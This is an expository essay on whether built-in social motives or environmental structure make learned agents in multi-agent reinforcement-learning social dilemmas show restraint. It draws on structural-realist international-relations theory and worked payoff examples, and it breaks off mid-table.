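# Social Motives and Environmental Structure as Causes of Restraint among Learned Agents

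## The question, the agents and the test games

Learned agents are programs whose behaviour comes from training, either through trial and error for reward or as language models. Over the past decade, researchers have put groups of them into small simulated worlds, rewarded each agent for its own success, and watched how the agents treat one another. In some groups, agents attack their rivals, use up a shared resource or leave the common work to others. In other groups, they show restraint, meaning they forgo a gain they could have had at others' expense.

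It is not obvious what makes learned agents show restraint. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of identical, selfish learners to collect apples. They changed only the environment, and found that the learners shot at each other more where apples were scarce than where they were plentiful. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) kept the environment fixed and gave the agents a dislike of unequal earnings. Groups of these agents held back where purely selfish groups had not.

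There are two explanations for restraint. One is motive, meaning whatever the designers have built the agent to care about besides its own reward. The other is structure, meaning how scarce the resource is, how many agents share it, how long they interact, and whether any agent can punish or bind another.

Scholars of international relations have long had much the same argument about states. They use "anarchy" to mean the absence of an authority able to enforce agreements among the actors, not chaos. Structural realism (or neorealism) is the theory that anarchy and the distribution of power, more than the actors' character, produce rivalry and war. Kenneth Waltz gave it its best-known form in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* contrasts Waltz with the earlier realist Hans Morgenthau, who traced the struggle for power to human nature.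 The simulated worlds are anarchic in this sense unless the experimenter adds an enforcer. The experimenter can also run the same situation again with different motives, which no historian of states can do.

### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. In the standard setting, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, lay out for single agents and for groups, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward; then the cycle repeats. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: it assigns a probability to each possible action, given what the agent observes. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected sum of future rewards,

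V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. Leibo and colleagues set γ at 0.99 by default. An apple 100 steps away then weighs about 0.37 as much as an apple now, and one 500 steps away less than 0.01. Their episodes last 1,000 steps, so a shortage late in an episode hardly counts at its start.

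Their agents learn by a method called Q-learning. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in situation s, and after each step that leads to a new situation s′ training nudges the estimate toward what happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The term in brackets is the error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far one error moves the estimate. At first the agent acts at random; by the end of training it takes the action with the highest estimate about nine times in ten. Nobody tells the agent what any action is for, so if it ends up shooting, that is because shooting raised its estimated reward. Hughes and colleagues used a different algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly, but the principle is the same.

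With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a separate reward function for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all the players' actions. In the games discussed here, the players see only part of the map. Hughes and colleagues gave each player a window of 15 by 15 squares.

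Each agent in both experiments learns independently and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a kind of bounded rationality, because no agent reasons about how its rivals learn. This matters when applying the results to states, because these agents cannot make promises, and a threat works on them only after they have suffered the threatened harm often enough.

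The reward that the environment itself pays, such as one point per apple, is the extrinsic reward. A designer can add an intrinsic reward, computed inside the agent, so that training maximises

total reward = extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward.

Researchers give an agent a social motive through the intrinsic part of its reward, which might include a penalty whenever the agent earns more than its neighbours. The learning algorithm treats intrinsic and extrinsic rewards alike, but the usual measure of a group's success, the collective return, adds up only the agents' extrinsic rewards. Smaller intrinsic penalties therefore do not raise the collective return by themselves.

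### Greed, fear and the social dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which all do better if all cooperate, yet greed or fear gives each a reason to defect. The simplest version has two players who each choose once, and four possible payoffs. R is the reward when both cooperate and P the punishment when both defect. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S and the defector gets the temptation T. The game is a social dilemma, in the formulation that Leibo and colleagues use, when all of the following hold:

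- R > P: cooperating together beats defecting together.
- R > S: cooperating together beats cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: cooperating together beats an even chance of exploiting or being the one exploited.
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

Greed and fear are differences between payoffs here, and a program with no emotions at all can face either. Leibo and colleagues illustrate them with three classic games, whose payoffs separate the two neatly:

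| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In Chicken, a player defects only to exploit a cooperator, because cooperating is better against a defector. In Stag Hunt, nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, so the only reason to defect is that the other player might defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both reasons apply, so defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does.

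Real conflicts seldom come down to a single choice between two actions. In a simulated world, an agent has to learn how to cooperate or defect over hundreds of steps, and may do either badly or only partly. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels to whole policies. They choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires at its rival, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between get no label. They then play the labelled policies against each other and average the rewards to estimate R, S, T and P. If these estimates satisfy the inequalities, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma.

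A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so it is usually replaced by a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. For one player in a group of N, the diagram plots two lines against k, the number of other players who cooperate. C(k) is what the player earns by cooperating, and D(k) is what the player earns by defecting. With two players, each line has two points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator earns 0 against a defector and 3 against another cooperator, while a defector earns 1 and 4 against the same opponents, so the defection line is higher at both points. The lines cross in Chicken, where defecting earns more only if the other player cooperates, and in Stag Hunt, where defecting earns more only if the other player defects.

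The conditions of Hughes and colleagues carry over directly. Full cooperation must beat full defection, C(N−1) > D(0), and must beat being the only cooperator, C(N−1) > C(0). Fear means that D(k) > C(k) when few others cooperate, and greed means that D(k) > C(k) when many do. At least one of the two must hold. Their list has no counterpart to 2R > T + S. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) does require the group's total payoff to rise with every added cooperator. This requirement ruled out one candidate game, in which the total was highest with a single defector.

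Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, explain how to read such a diagram. If the line for one choice lies above the other everywhere, that choice dominates, and the only stable outcome (the Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by switching alone) is for everybody to make it. Another curve, the average over all players, shows how much the group loses at that equilibrium.

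Hughes and colleagues produced the cooperators and defectors for their diagrams by changing the games. In a harvesting game, they made cooperators by barring some agents from picking apples where few were left. In a cleaning game, they made free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the others a small share of the group's reward to encourage them to clean. The diagrams are therefore evidence about the incentives between those particular policies, but give little evidence about what an agent will learn without these changes. Researchers still use Schelling diagrams. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), for example, use them to check that the games in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine fast simulated environments, are dilemmas.

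### Four games

Most of the evidence on restraint comes from a handful of grid worlds, seen from above, in which agents move, turn and fire beams.

**Gathering** has two players and a patch of apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and reappears after a fixed delay, however many the players have taken, so they can't use up the patch. A player can fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. A hit doesn't change either player's score. The shooter benefits only by picking apples alone while the rival is gone, and loses picking time while aiming. The experimenter controls how long apples take to reappear, which sets how scarce they are, and how long a removed player stays out. Leibo and colleagues call the length of the removal the "cost of conflict", which is slightly misleading because a longer removal hurts the loser more but also gives the winner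 more time alone with the apples.

In **Wolfpack**, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, each wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The rule reflects the idea that two wolves can guard a carcass from scavengers better than one. A wolf defects by hunting alone. The experimenter varies the radius and the bonus for a joint capture.

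**Harvest** is a commons with five players, in which each apple gives a reward of 1. On each step an empty spot regrows with probability 0.05 if at least three apples remain within two squares of it, 0.02 if two remain, 0.005 if one does, and 0 if none does. The average wait is therefore 20 steps with three or more apples nearby and 200 with only one. A patch picked clean stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps. Whoever takes an apple gets all of it, while everyone nearby shares the loss of future growth. Perolat and colleagues add that even an agent that understood this could not solve the problem by holding back alone, because the others would eat what it left. In Commons Harvest, a closely related game, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* reports that an agent gets more reward by defecting however many of the others defect, so greed and fear are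 both present, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

**Cleanup** also has five players and apples worth 1, but the apples grow in a field fed by a separate river. On each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and past a certain level they stop growing. Every episode starts just above that level, so no apples grow until an agent removes some waste with a cleaning beam. Cleaning earns no reward and, under the rules of Hughes and colleagues, carries no penalty, but agents lose time in the field while they clean, and the others can eat the apples.

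The incentives in Cleanup are milder than in Harvest. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) explains that the diagram Hughes and colleagues drew for Cleanup meets the greed condition, because a player does better by not cleaning when the other four clean. Fear gives players little reason not to clean, since everybody earns zero if nobody cleans and a lone cleaner cannot earn less than that, fines aside. This puts Cleanup closer to Chicken, though small rule changes can undo this. In the version in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), each use of the cleaning beam subtracts a point, so a lone cleaner whose apples go to others can finish below zero.

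In both Harvest and Cleanup, every player also has a beam that fines its target. A hit takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, who stays in the game. A miss takes no points. The older commons game of Perolat and colleagues, from which Harvest takes its regrowth idea, instead had a time-out beam that removed the target for 25 steps and took no points from either player. The two beams create different incentives. Removing a rival immediately leaves more apples for the shooter, whereas a fine can benefit the shooter only later, if the rival learns to behave differently.

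### Three kinds of restraint

The word restraint thus covers different things in different games. In Gathering it means not attacking, in Harvest not overusing, and in Cleanup contributing. (Wolfpack fits none of these well. Its cooperators have to find each other and coordinate, and what they give up is mostly a quick solo kill.)

The distinction matters because an untrained or lazy agent shows restraint by default in one game and defects by default in another. It is peaceful in Gathering if it never learns to aim, but a free-rider in Cleanup if it never learns to clean. Hughes and colleagues similarly contrast the "passive abstention" that Harvest requires with the "active provision" that Cleanup does. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) divides the games by who bears the burden. In Cleanup the cleaners bear it and everybody benefits, while in Gathering every agent faces the same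 temptation. That paper classes Gathering as a shared-resource game, which is reasonable for its purposes, but in the original version the apples return on a timer and the only issue is violence between the players. For a question about conflict, it is better to treat overuse and attack separately.

This matters because the best-known results on social motives come from Harvest and Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues tested inequity aversion in these two games, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) tests a newer blend of altruism and fairness in the same games, with the same fine of 50. The games are also now used with newer kinds of agents than they were built for. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) add hidden rules to both games and run language models such as GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in them.

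These games provide only indirect evidence about aggression. A motive that gets agents to clean a river has outweighed the reward from collecting apples, but it might not outweigh the gain from knocking out a rival. Neither game tests this, because the only weapon in them brings its user no immediate gain. In Harvest, agents can also use fines to police overuse, so an agent that fires often may be helping to preserve the orchard. The number of shots would then be a poor measure of restraint.

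### What each comparison can show

Motive and structure can't be separated by the mathematics alone. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma above have a motive that subtracts half a point for every point by which they out-earn the other. Exploiting a cooperator now brings 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. This removes greed but leaves fear, which turns the game into a Stag Hunt. But an outside authority that fined exploiters 2 points would produce exactly the same numbers, and a learner trained on them would have no reason to behave differently. This report therefore classifies causes by where the change is made. Whatever the environment rewards or permits counts as structure, including any fines and contracts that its rules enforce, and whatever the agent computes for itself counts as motive. A few causes fit neither category. For example, Leibo and colleagues also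 vary the discount factor, the store of past experience and the size of the neural network, which are properties of the learner but not attitudes towards others.

The simplest experiment varies one cause and holds the other fixed. Training the same selfish learners in a poor orchard and a rich one shows whether structure can change behaviour without a change of motive. It cannot show that motives have no effect, because it never varies them. Training selfish and guilt-prone agents in the same orchard shows what guilt does there, but not whether guilt would still restrain agents in a harsher orchard or be unnecessary in a milder one.

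Varying motives and worlds together is more informative but takes more computation, because every motive needs a training run in every world. Suppose guilt prevented a lot of shooting when apples were scarce but none when they were plentiful, because there was none to prevent. Then we couldn't say in general which cause matters more, only how much each matters at a given level of the other.

Another design uses simulated selection to determine the agents' motives. The experimenter starts with a population of agents whose intrinsic rewards differ, lets those that earn the most extrinsic reward leave more copies of themselves, and observes which motives remain after many generations. In this design, structure affects behaviour through motives. If guilt spreads under one set of rules and dies out under another, a structural realist can cite the result as support, since the situation determined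 whether guilt survived. But the agents that hold back do so because of a motive, and would stop if the experimenter removed it.

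## What theory predicts about motives and structure

Structural realists accept that states have motives, but hold that anarchy pushes states with very different motives into much the same behaviour, so replacing a greedy government with a contented one would change less than one might hope. Their critics reply that contented states have nothing to fight about. Neither argument depends on the actors being states, and each amounts to a claim about the payoffs T, R, P and S.

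### The structural case

Waltz (1959), in *Man, the State and War*, sorted explanations of war into three "images" according to whether they place the main cause in human behaviour, in the internal make-up of states, or in the anarchy among states. The images can be combined, since greed or fanaticism may start a particular war while anarchy explains why nothing prevented it. But Waltz doubted that better people or better governments would bring lasting peace. In the preface to the 2001 edition, he wrote that reliable peace among states under anarchy would require "the uniform and enduring perfection of all of them". A single aggressor would undermine that peace, and so would reasonable doubt about whether a peaceful state will stay peaceful.

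In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz left out human nature and domestic politics and assumed only that states want at least to survive. In his theory, states that ignore the competition lose ground and the others copy whoever is doing well, so rivals come to behave alike even if they began with different aims. Craig (2025) applies this to moral appeals, which structural realists put aside because they think such appeals can have no effect.

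In the 2001 preface, Waltz wrote that the closer the competition, the more states care about relative gains, meaning how much they get compared with their rivals, and the less they care about absolute gains. He thought it prudent for a state to turn down a profitable bargain if its rival would profit more, since the rival could use its larger share to build a larger army, though an observer might attribute the refusal to envy. A designer who makes agents dislike falling behind is therefore adding by hand a concern that Waltz thought the situation would produce anyway.

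Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, described how states satisfied with what they have can still end up arming against each other. The security dilemma is that much of what a state does to protect itself leaves its neighbours less secure. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever the British intended.

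Jervis begins from the Stag Hunt, in which all players have the same first choice but may still fail to reach it. Suppose a player with the payoffs given earlier (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0) believes that the other will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating earns 4p on average and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better only if p is above 0.5. If the player is more vulnerable, so that a betrayed cooperator loses 8, p has to exceed 0.9. If the player is less vulnerable and S is 0.5, p only has to exceed 1/3. The players want the same thing in all three cases, and only the payoff for misplaced trust differs.

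Jervis considers this cost the strongest driver of the dilemma. A hunter who will starve without food today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his friends. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent because it had time to respond to an aggressor. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not wait, and its minister Metternich claimed a right to interfere in the affairs of weaker neighbours. More generally, cooperation becomes more likely when R or S rises, when T or P falls, or when each side becomes more confident that the other will cooperate.

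Two features of the available weapons matter especially: whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether others can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Jervis combines them to define four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous; states that want only safety behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but all may be able to feel safe at once |
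| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

In Jervis's view, Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world largely because its leaders believed that attack had a big advantage, a belief that trenches and machine guns proved wrong. Gathering seems to belong in the same category, since no player has a shield and all carry the same beam. If Jervis is right, players should find it hard to hold back from attacking even when they only want apples, which are all that the game rewards.

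Jervis's argument is mostly about structure, but he also allows for motives. If each side comes to value the other's well-being, each gains from mutual cooperation both directly and through its pleasure that the other is doing well. In the notation used here, such a motive raises R.

John Mearsheimer's version of the theory, offensive realism, is bleaker. His states are "concerned mainly with figuring out how to survive" (quoted in *Mearsheimer, Realism, and the Ukraine War*), and no agency protects them from each other. All have some ability to attack, and none can be certain what the others intend. A state is safest when it is much stronger than all the others, so states that merely want to survive look for chances to gain power at others' expense. Structural realists all accept that states must look after themselves, but they disagree over whether states stop seeking power once they have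 enough, as *The Best Defense*, The National Interest's review of Mearsheimer's 2001 book, explains. According to Gowan's *A Calculus of Power*, Mearsheimer holds that a great power puts its survival at risk if it does not pursue hegemony.

Mearsheimer has not softened this position since. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026) covers 226 years of great-power competition, and a summary in India's World quotes its central claim: "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete". But his *War and International Politics* traces war mainly to the nature of politics, an activity in which violence is always possible. That claim applies to people who disagree whether or not they have a government over them, so even Mearsheimer does not rest his whole case on anarchy.

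### The replies

Randall Schweller objected in 1996 that structural realism depends on an aggressor it leaves out. If every state wanted only to keep what it had, and all of them knew this, none would have a reason to arm. Fear of attack makes sense only if some states want to expand, or might. On this view, greed causes the conflict that structural realists wrongly attribute to anarchy.

States do not know that other states seek only security, but Andrew Kydd argued in 1997 that those that do can usually show it. An expansionist government would set back its own aims by giving up offensive forces or leaving weak neighbours alone, so a government that does these things gives others some reason to believe it is not expansionist. In the Stag Hunt, such signals raise p until cooperating is the better choice. Kydd's argument is persuasive where these signals exist, but Jervis's table suggests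 that they do not exist everywhere. Where offensive and defensive forces look alike, a peaceful state has fewer ways to prove that it is peaceful, so whether others can recognise its motives depends partly on structure.

Other critics question the logic. In *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Slenzok argues that three of Mearsheimer's five basic assumptions (uncertainty, the primacy of survival, and rationality), as Mearsheimer states them, do not produce a world in which states relentlessly seek hegemony. This seems right about the step from "others may be dangerous" to "become as strong as possible", since a bid for hegemony can itself provoke the attack that the state fears. A similar question about Waltz appears in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare: do his premises lead to his conclusions, or do they leave room for more kinds of international politics than he allowed?

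Charles Glaser argues, most fully in a 2010 book, that three things jointly determine whether a rational state competes: its own motives, its material situation (power, and the balance between attack and defence), and what it knows about the motives of others. A state that wants only security should compete in some conditions and cooperate in others. A greedy state may hold back if attacking is hard. Glaser's account is less striking than Mearsheimer's but easier to test, because he specifies which variables to change.

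Alexander Wendt rejected the premise, shared by the others, that motives are fixed from outside the situation. In a 1992 article, and at more length in a 1999 book, he argued that anarchy has no fixed consequence, because states learn from dealing with each other whether to treat one another as enemies, as rivals who compete within limits, or as friends. He held that all three patterns are possible without a world government. Wendt pointed out that the United States worries far less about Britain's many nuclear weapons than about a few North Korean ones.

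The effect of giving every agent in a group benign motives depends on what "benign" means. Suppose first that the agents want only to keep what they have. Mearsheimer expects them to go on competing for power. Waltz expects suspicion to persist. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism* reports his reasoning that a state without an external authority above it can't be sure that today's friend won't be tomorrow's enemy. Schweller expects very little conflict, as does Kydd once the agents have had a chance to show their motives. Jervis and Glaser expect conflict where attack is easy and trust is low, and restraint elsewhere. Wendt's prediction would depend on how the agents' first encounters went.

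Now suppose instead that the agents care how the others fare. Realists argue mostly about actors who lack greed, and much less about actors who care about others. The difference between these two kinds of actors is large even in the simplest game.

### Two benign motives in one Prisoner's Dilemma

One example is the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, where both players have one of two motives.

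The first motive is regard for the other player's reward. Each player counts a share s of its own reward and a share 1 − s of the other's. A selfish player has s = 1, and a player that weighs both equally has s = 0.5. This formula is the two-player case of the reward exchange in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, where agents commit in advance to hand over a fixed proportion of their rewards.

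The second motive is inequity aversion, in the form that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed for people and Hughes and colleagues adapted for learned agents. With two players, the value to player i is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its own reward and rⱼ the other's. The number α measures how much it dislikes being behind (disadvantageous aversion, roughly envy) and β how much it dislikes being ahead (advantageous aversion, roughly guilt). The four outcomes then have these values for the player:

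| Player's move | Other's move | Plain reward | With regard for the other | With inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 − 4s | −4α |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4s | 4 − 4β |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a player with regard for the other's reward, cooperating against a cooperator is better than defecting if 3 > 4s, which means s < 0.75. Cooperating against a defector is better if 4 − 4s > 1, which gives the same condition. A player that gives the other's reward more than a quarter of the weight therefore has neither greed, the incentive to defect against a cooperator, nor fear, the incentive to defect against a defector. It will cooperate whatever it expects the other to do.

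Raising T to 5 changes the structure. Cooperating with a cooperator now requires 3 > 5s, so the limit on s falls to 0.60. (The limit against a defector is 0.80, so greed sets the overall limit.) A player with s = 0.7, who cooperated unconditionally in the original game, now exploits any cooperator it meets. To restore unconditional cooperation, a designer could lower s below 0.60 or return T to 4. Within this game, motive and structure can therefore substitute for each other, and the limits on s show how large a change in one offsets a given change in the other.

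Lowering T to 3.5 weakens greed but increases the regard for others that cooperation requires, as the limit on s drops to about 0.71. Cooperating with a defector now gives the defector only 3.5, so a player who cares about the defector has less reason to do it. With T back at 4 and P raised to 1.5, a player with s = 0.7 values mutual cooperation at 3 and exploiting a cooperator at 2.8, so it would cooperate with a cooperator. But it values being exploited at 1.2 and mutual defection at 1.5, so its regard for others is not enough to remove fear. It is now in a Stag Hunt, where whether it cooperates depends on whether it trusts the other player to cooperate.

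Group size changes the exchange rate as well. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* works through a game in which n players can each pay into a common fund, the game multiplies the fund by k, and everyone gets an equal part. Paying in a dollar costs the payer a dollar and returns k/n to each player, so a player with self-interest s contributes when s < k/n. If k is 3, the limit is 0.75 with four players and 0.5 with six. The players in the larger group have to care more about each other to do the same thing, though nothing about the players has changed. (The paper's own example uses two multipliers, a higher one for small contributions and a lower one above a certain amount, so agents with moderate regard for others contribute up to that amount and stop.)

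Inequity aversion, by contrast, can remove greed but not fear. The half-point penalty described earlier (β = 0.5) removed greed, and any β of at least 0.25 does the same, though at exactly 0.25 the player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting against a cooperator. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −4α, which is at most zero, while defecting is worth 1, so no value of α or β makes cooperation the better reply. Guilt (β) doesn't affect this choice because neither option puts the player ahead of a defector. Envy (α) widens the fear gap from 1 for selfish players to 1 + 4α.

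A group of fair-minded players has two stable outcomes, one in which all cooperate and one in which all defect, and which one it reaches depends on trust. With β = 0.5 and no envy (α = 0), a player should cooperate if it thinks the other will do so with a probability above 0.5. With α also at 0.5, that threshold rises to 0.75. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people dislike being behind more than being ahead, which would make α larger than β. In this game, then, people with the usual human sense of fairness who would never exploit a cooperator still need a good deal of reassurance before they cooperate.

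This is close to the situation the structural realists had in mind, in which players with no wish to exploit each other are stuck in mutual defection because neither dares to cooperate first. But the example counts against the stronger claim that motives make no difference, because players with enough regard for each other are not stuck. The two motives differ in how they treat the worst outcome, being exploited. A fair-minded player suffers the loss and resents the gap, while a player with regard for the other suffers the same loss but takes some satisfaction in the other's gain.

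A player may give up apples for that satisfaction. In the original game, a player with s = 0.7 who meets a selfish one cooperates every time and earns nothing, while the selfish player earns 4. The pair's collective return of 4 is twice what two defectors would get, so the group gains, but the cooperator doesn't, at least in apples. If agents that earn little leave few copies of themselves, the cooperator's motive would soon disappear. This makes Waltz's insistence that all states would have to be perfect look more reasonable.

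### When altruism makes outcomes worse

It would be natural to conclude that more regard for others is always at least as good for the group. Work on congestion games shows that this is false. In a congestion game, players choose among roads or other resources, and each resource becomes more costly as more players use it. Researchers measure the damage from uncoordinated choices with the price of anarchy, which in its usual form is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost possible. A value of 1 means that nothing is lost. ("Anarchy" here means only that nobody directs the traffic.)

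An example with two drivers shows how altruism can do harm. Ann's direct route is road X, and Ben's is road Y. Each road takes 10 minutes if one driver uses it and 20 if both do. Each driver can also take a detour along the other driver's road and then a private lane, which takes another 15 minutes. Each trip takes 10 minutes if both drivers go direct and 25 if both take their detours.

Selfish drivers never stay on the detours. If Ann switches to X, her trip falls from 25 minutes to 20. She now shares X with Ben, whose trip rises to 35 minutes, so he switches to his own direct route, and both trips then take 10 minutes. If Ann cares about Ben's time as much as her own, she stays on her detour, because switching would save her 5 minutes but add 10 to his trip. Ben stays for the same reason. Two considerate drivers can therefore spend a total of 50 minutes on trips that could take 20. They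 stay stuck when the share s is at or below two-thirds. A player with s = 0.55, who would cooperate in both the T = 4 and the T = 5 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, would get stuck here.

The good outcome, in which drivers take the direct routes, is an equilibrium for altruists too. But altruism also makes the bad outcome stable, because altruists do not make the selfish switch that would have ended it. Only a joint switch would help, and each driver considers only what happens if they switch alone.

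Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues reported in 2010 that altruism can worsen the price of anarchy in congestion games with a finite number of players. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, extended the analysis to several classes of game and found that the effect varies. The worst-case bound gets worse as altruism increases in linear congestion games and in games where players split the cost of shared facilities. It stays the same in valid utility games, and it improves in symmetric singleton congestion games, where every player picks one resource from the same list. Part of the reason for the improvement is that when drivers each pick one road from a common list and delays rise in proportion to traffic, any wasteful arrangement has at least one driver who could lower the total delay by moving alone, and an altruist will make that move.

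Harm can also come from mixing altruists with selfish players. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied traffic with very many drivers, each with a negligible effect on congestion, some fully altruistic and the rest fully selfish. Altruists leave roads where an extra car would delay many others, but selfish drivers can take the space, and the resulting traffic pattern may be worse than the original. In the networks Brown analysed, the worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, grows as delays rise more steeply with traffic, and vanishes as the altruistic share approaches none or all. A designer who makes half the agents altruistic could therefore get a worse outcome than one who leaves them all selfish.

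These bounds describe the worst case, and a typical road network may be far from them. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) cites an earlier proof that altruism cannot worsen congestion in one restricted family of networks, provided that delays rise linearly with traffic. The results also concern congestion, and the drivers' example isn't a social dilemma, since selfish drivers do perfectly well in it. In other games too, nobody can tell whether a kind motive will help without looking at the situation in which it operates.

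### What calculation cannot settle

The matrix game has no option to punish, so a player who dislikes being behind can only defect in return. This is why envy looked purely harmful above. In Harvest and Cleanup such a player can fine the free-rider, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that envy might then support cooperation by giving agents a motive to police one another. Of the values they tried, α = 5 and β = 0.05 gave the strongest results. Judged only by the Prisoner's Dilemma above, these values would look like a bad choice, because exploiting a cooperator yields 3.8, still more than the 3 from cooperating, and the fear gap grows from 1 to 21.

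Theory often cannot predict which outcome players will reach in a game with two stable ones, such as the Stag Hunt. The states in Kydd's model interpret each other's behaviour and revise their beliefs, but independent learners hold no such beliefs and start out among rivals that act at random. They could drift into mutual defection before any of them has learned to cooperate competently, or they might equally never learn to defect well. The price of anarchy doesn't help predict the result, since it describes the worst equilibrium rather than the one that training produces.

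Realists also assume that states want to survive, but these agents don't. A player who is hit in Gathering only misses out on apples, and how many depends partly on how well both players have learned to shoot. Once T, R, P and S are known, the consequences can be worked out with algebra, but in a simulated world experimenters have to train the agents before they can find those payoffs.

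## Selfish learners in different environments

Leibo and colleagues rewarded their agents only for apples in Gathering and only for captures in Wolfpack, so no agent had a stake in how the other fared. They trained new pairs in many versions of each world.

### Scarcity and the gain from removing a rival

In Gathering, the experimenters varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a removed player stayed out of the game. Training lasted 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes. The experimenters measured aggression as the number of times a player fired divided by the time both players were present, since a player alone on the map has nobody to shoot.

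Agents fired often where apples were slow to return or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful or removals were brief. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the firing rate, the rate nearly always rose. Shooting itself earned no reward in any version, so the agents can only have learned it for the apples it freed up.

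A rough calculation, much simpler than the game, shows why both settings matter. Suppose a player can pick at most one apple every four steps, needs ten steps without picking to aim and land two hits, and faces a rival that doesn't shoot back.

| Apples appearing per step | Each player's take per step, both present | Take per step when alone | Removal that repays the aiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | More than 10 steps |
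| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | More than 40 steps |
| 0.5 or more | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |

In the poorest case, a player doubles its take by removing its rival. In the middle case, it can't pick fast enough to use everything the rival would have eaten, so the removal has to last much longer to be worthwhile. In the richest case, both players already pick at full speed, so removing the rival gains nothing. Leibo and colleagues give the same reason for the peaceful behavior they found where apples were most abundant.

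To find out what kind of dilemma each world posed, they used the method described earlier to estimate a separate payoff table of R, S, T and P for each combination of apple delay and removal time. The cooperators were peaceful policies from rich worlds with short removals, and the defectors were aggressive policies from poor worlds with long removals.

Some combinations were not social dilemmas. Most of the others had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival and take every apple. Fear came from the fact that a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some.

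The measured fear may be somewhat too large. The peaceful policies came from worlds where players had little need to dodge, so they may have lost to aggressors partly because they had little practice at dodging. A player that dodged well but still didn't shoot might have done better.

In Wolfpack, a larger bonus for joint captures and a larger capture radius both raised the average number of wolves present at a capture. The radius result is weaker evidence of changed behaviour than the bonus result, because a wider circle will include the second wolf more often even if neither wolf acts differently. Some wolves found each other first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. The payoff tables from different versions included all three classic games: Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

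### Behaviour that is hard to learn

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues changed the learners instead of the worlds.

| Change to the learner | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts the future less | More shooting | More lone hunting |
| Larger store of past experience | Less shooting | Less lone hunting |
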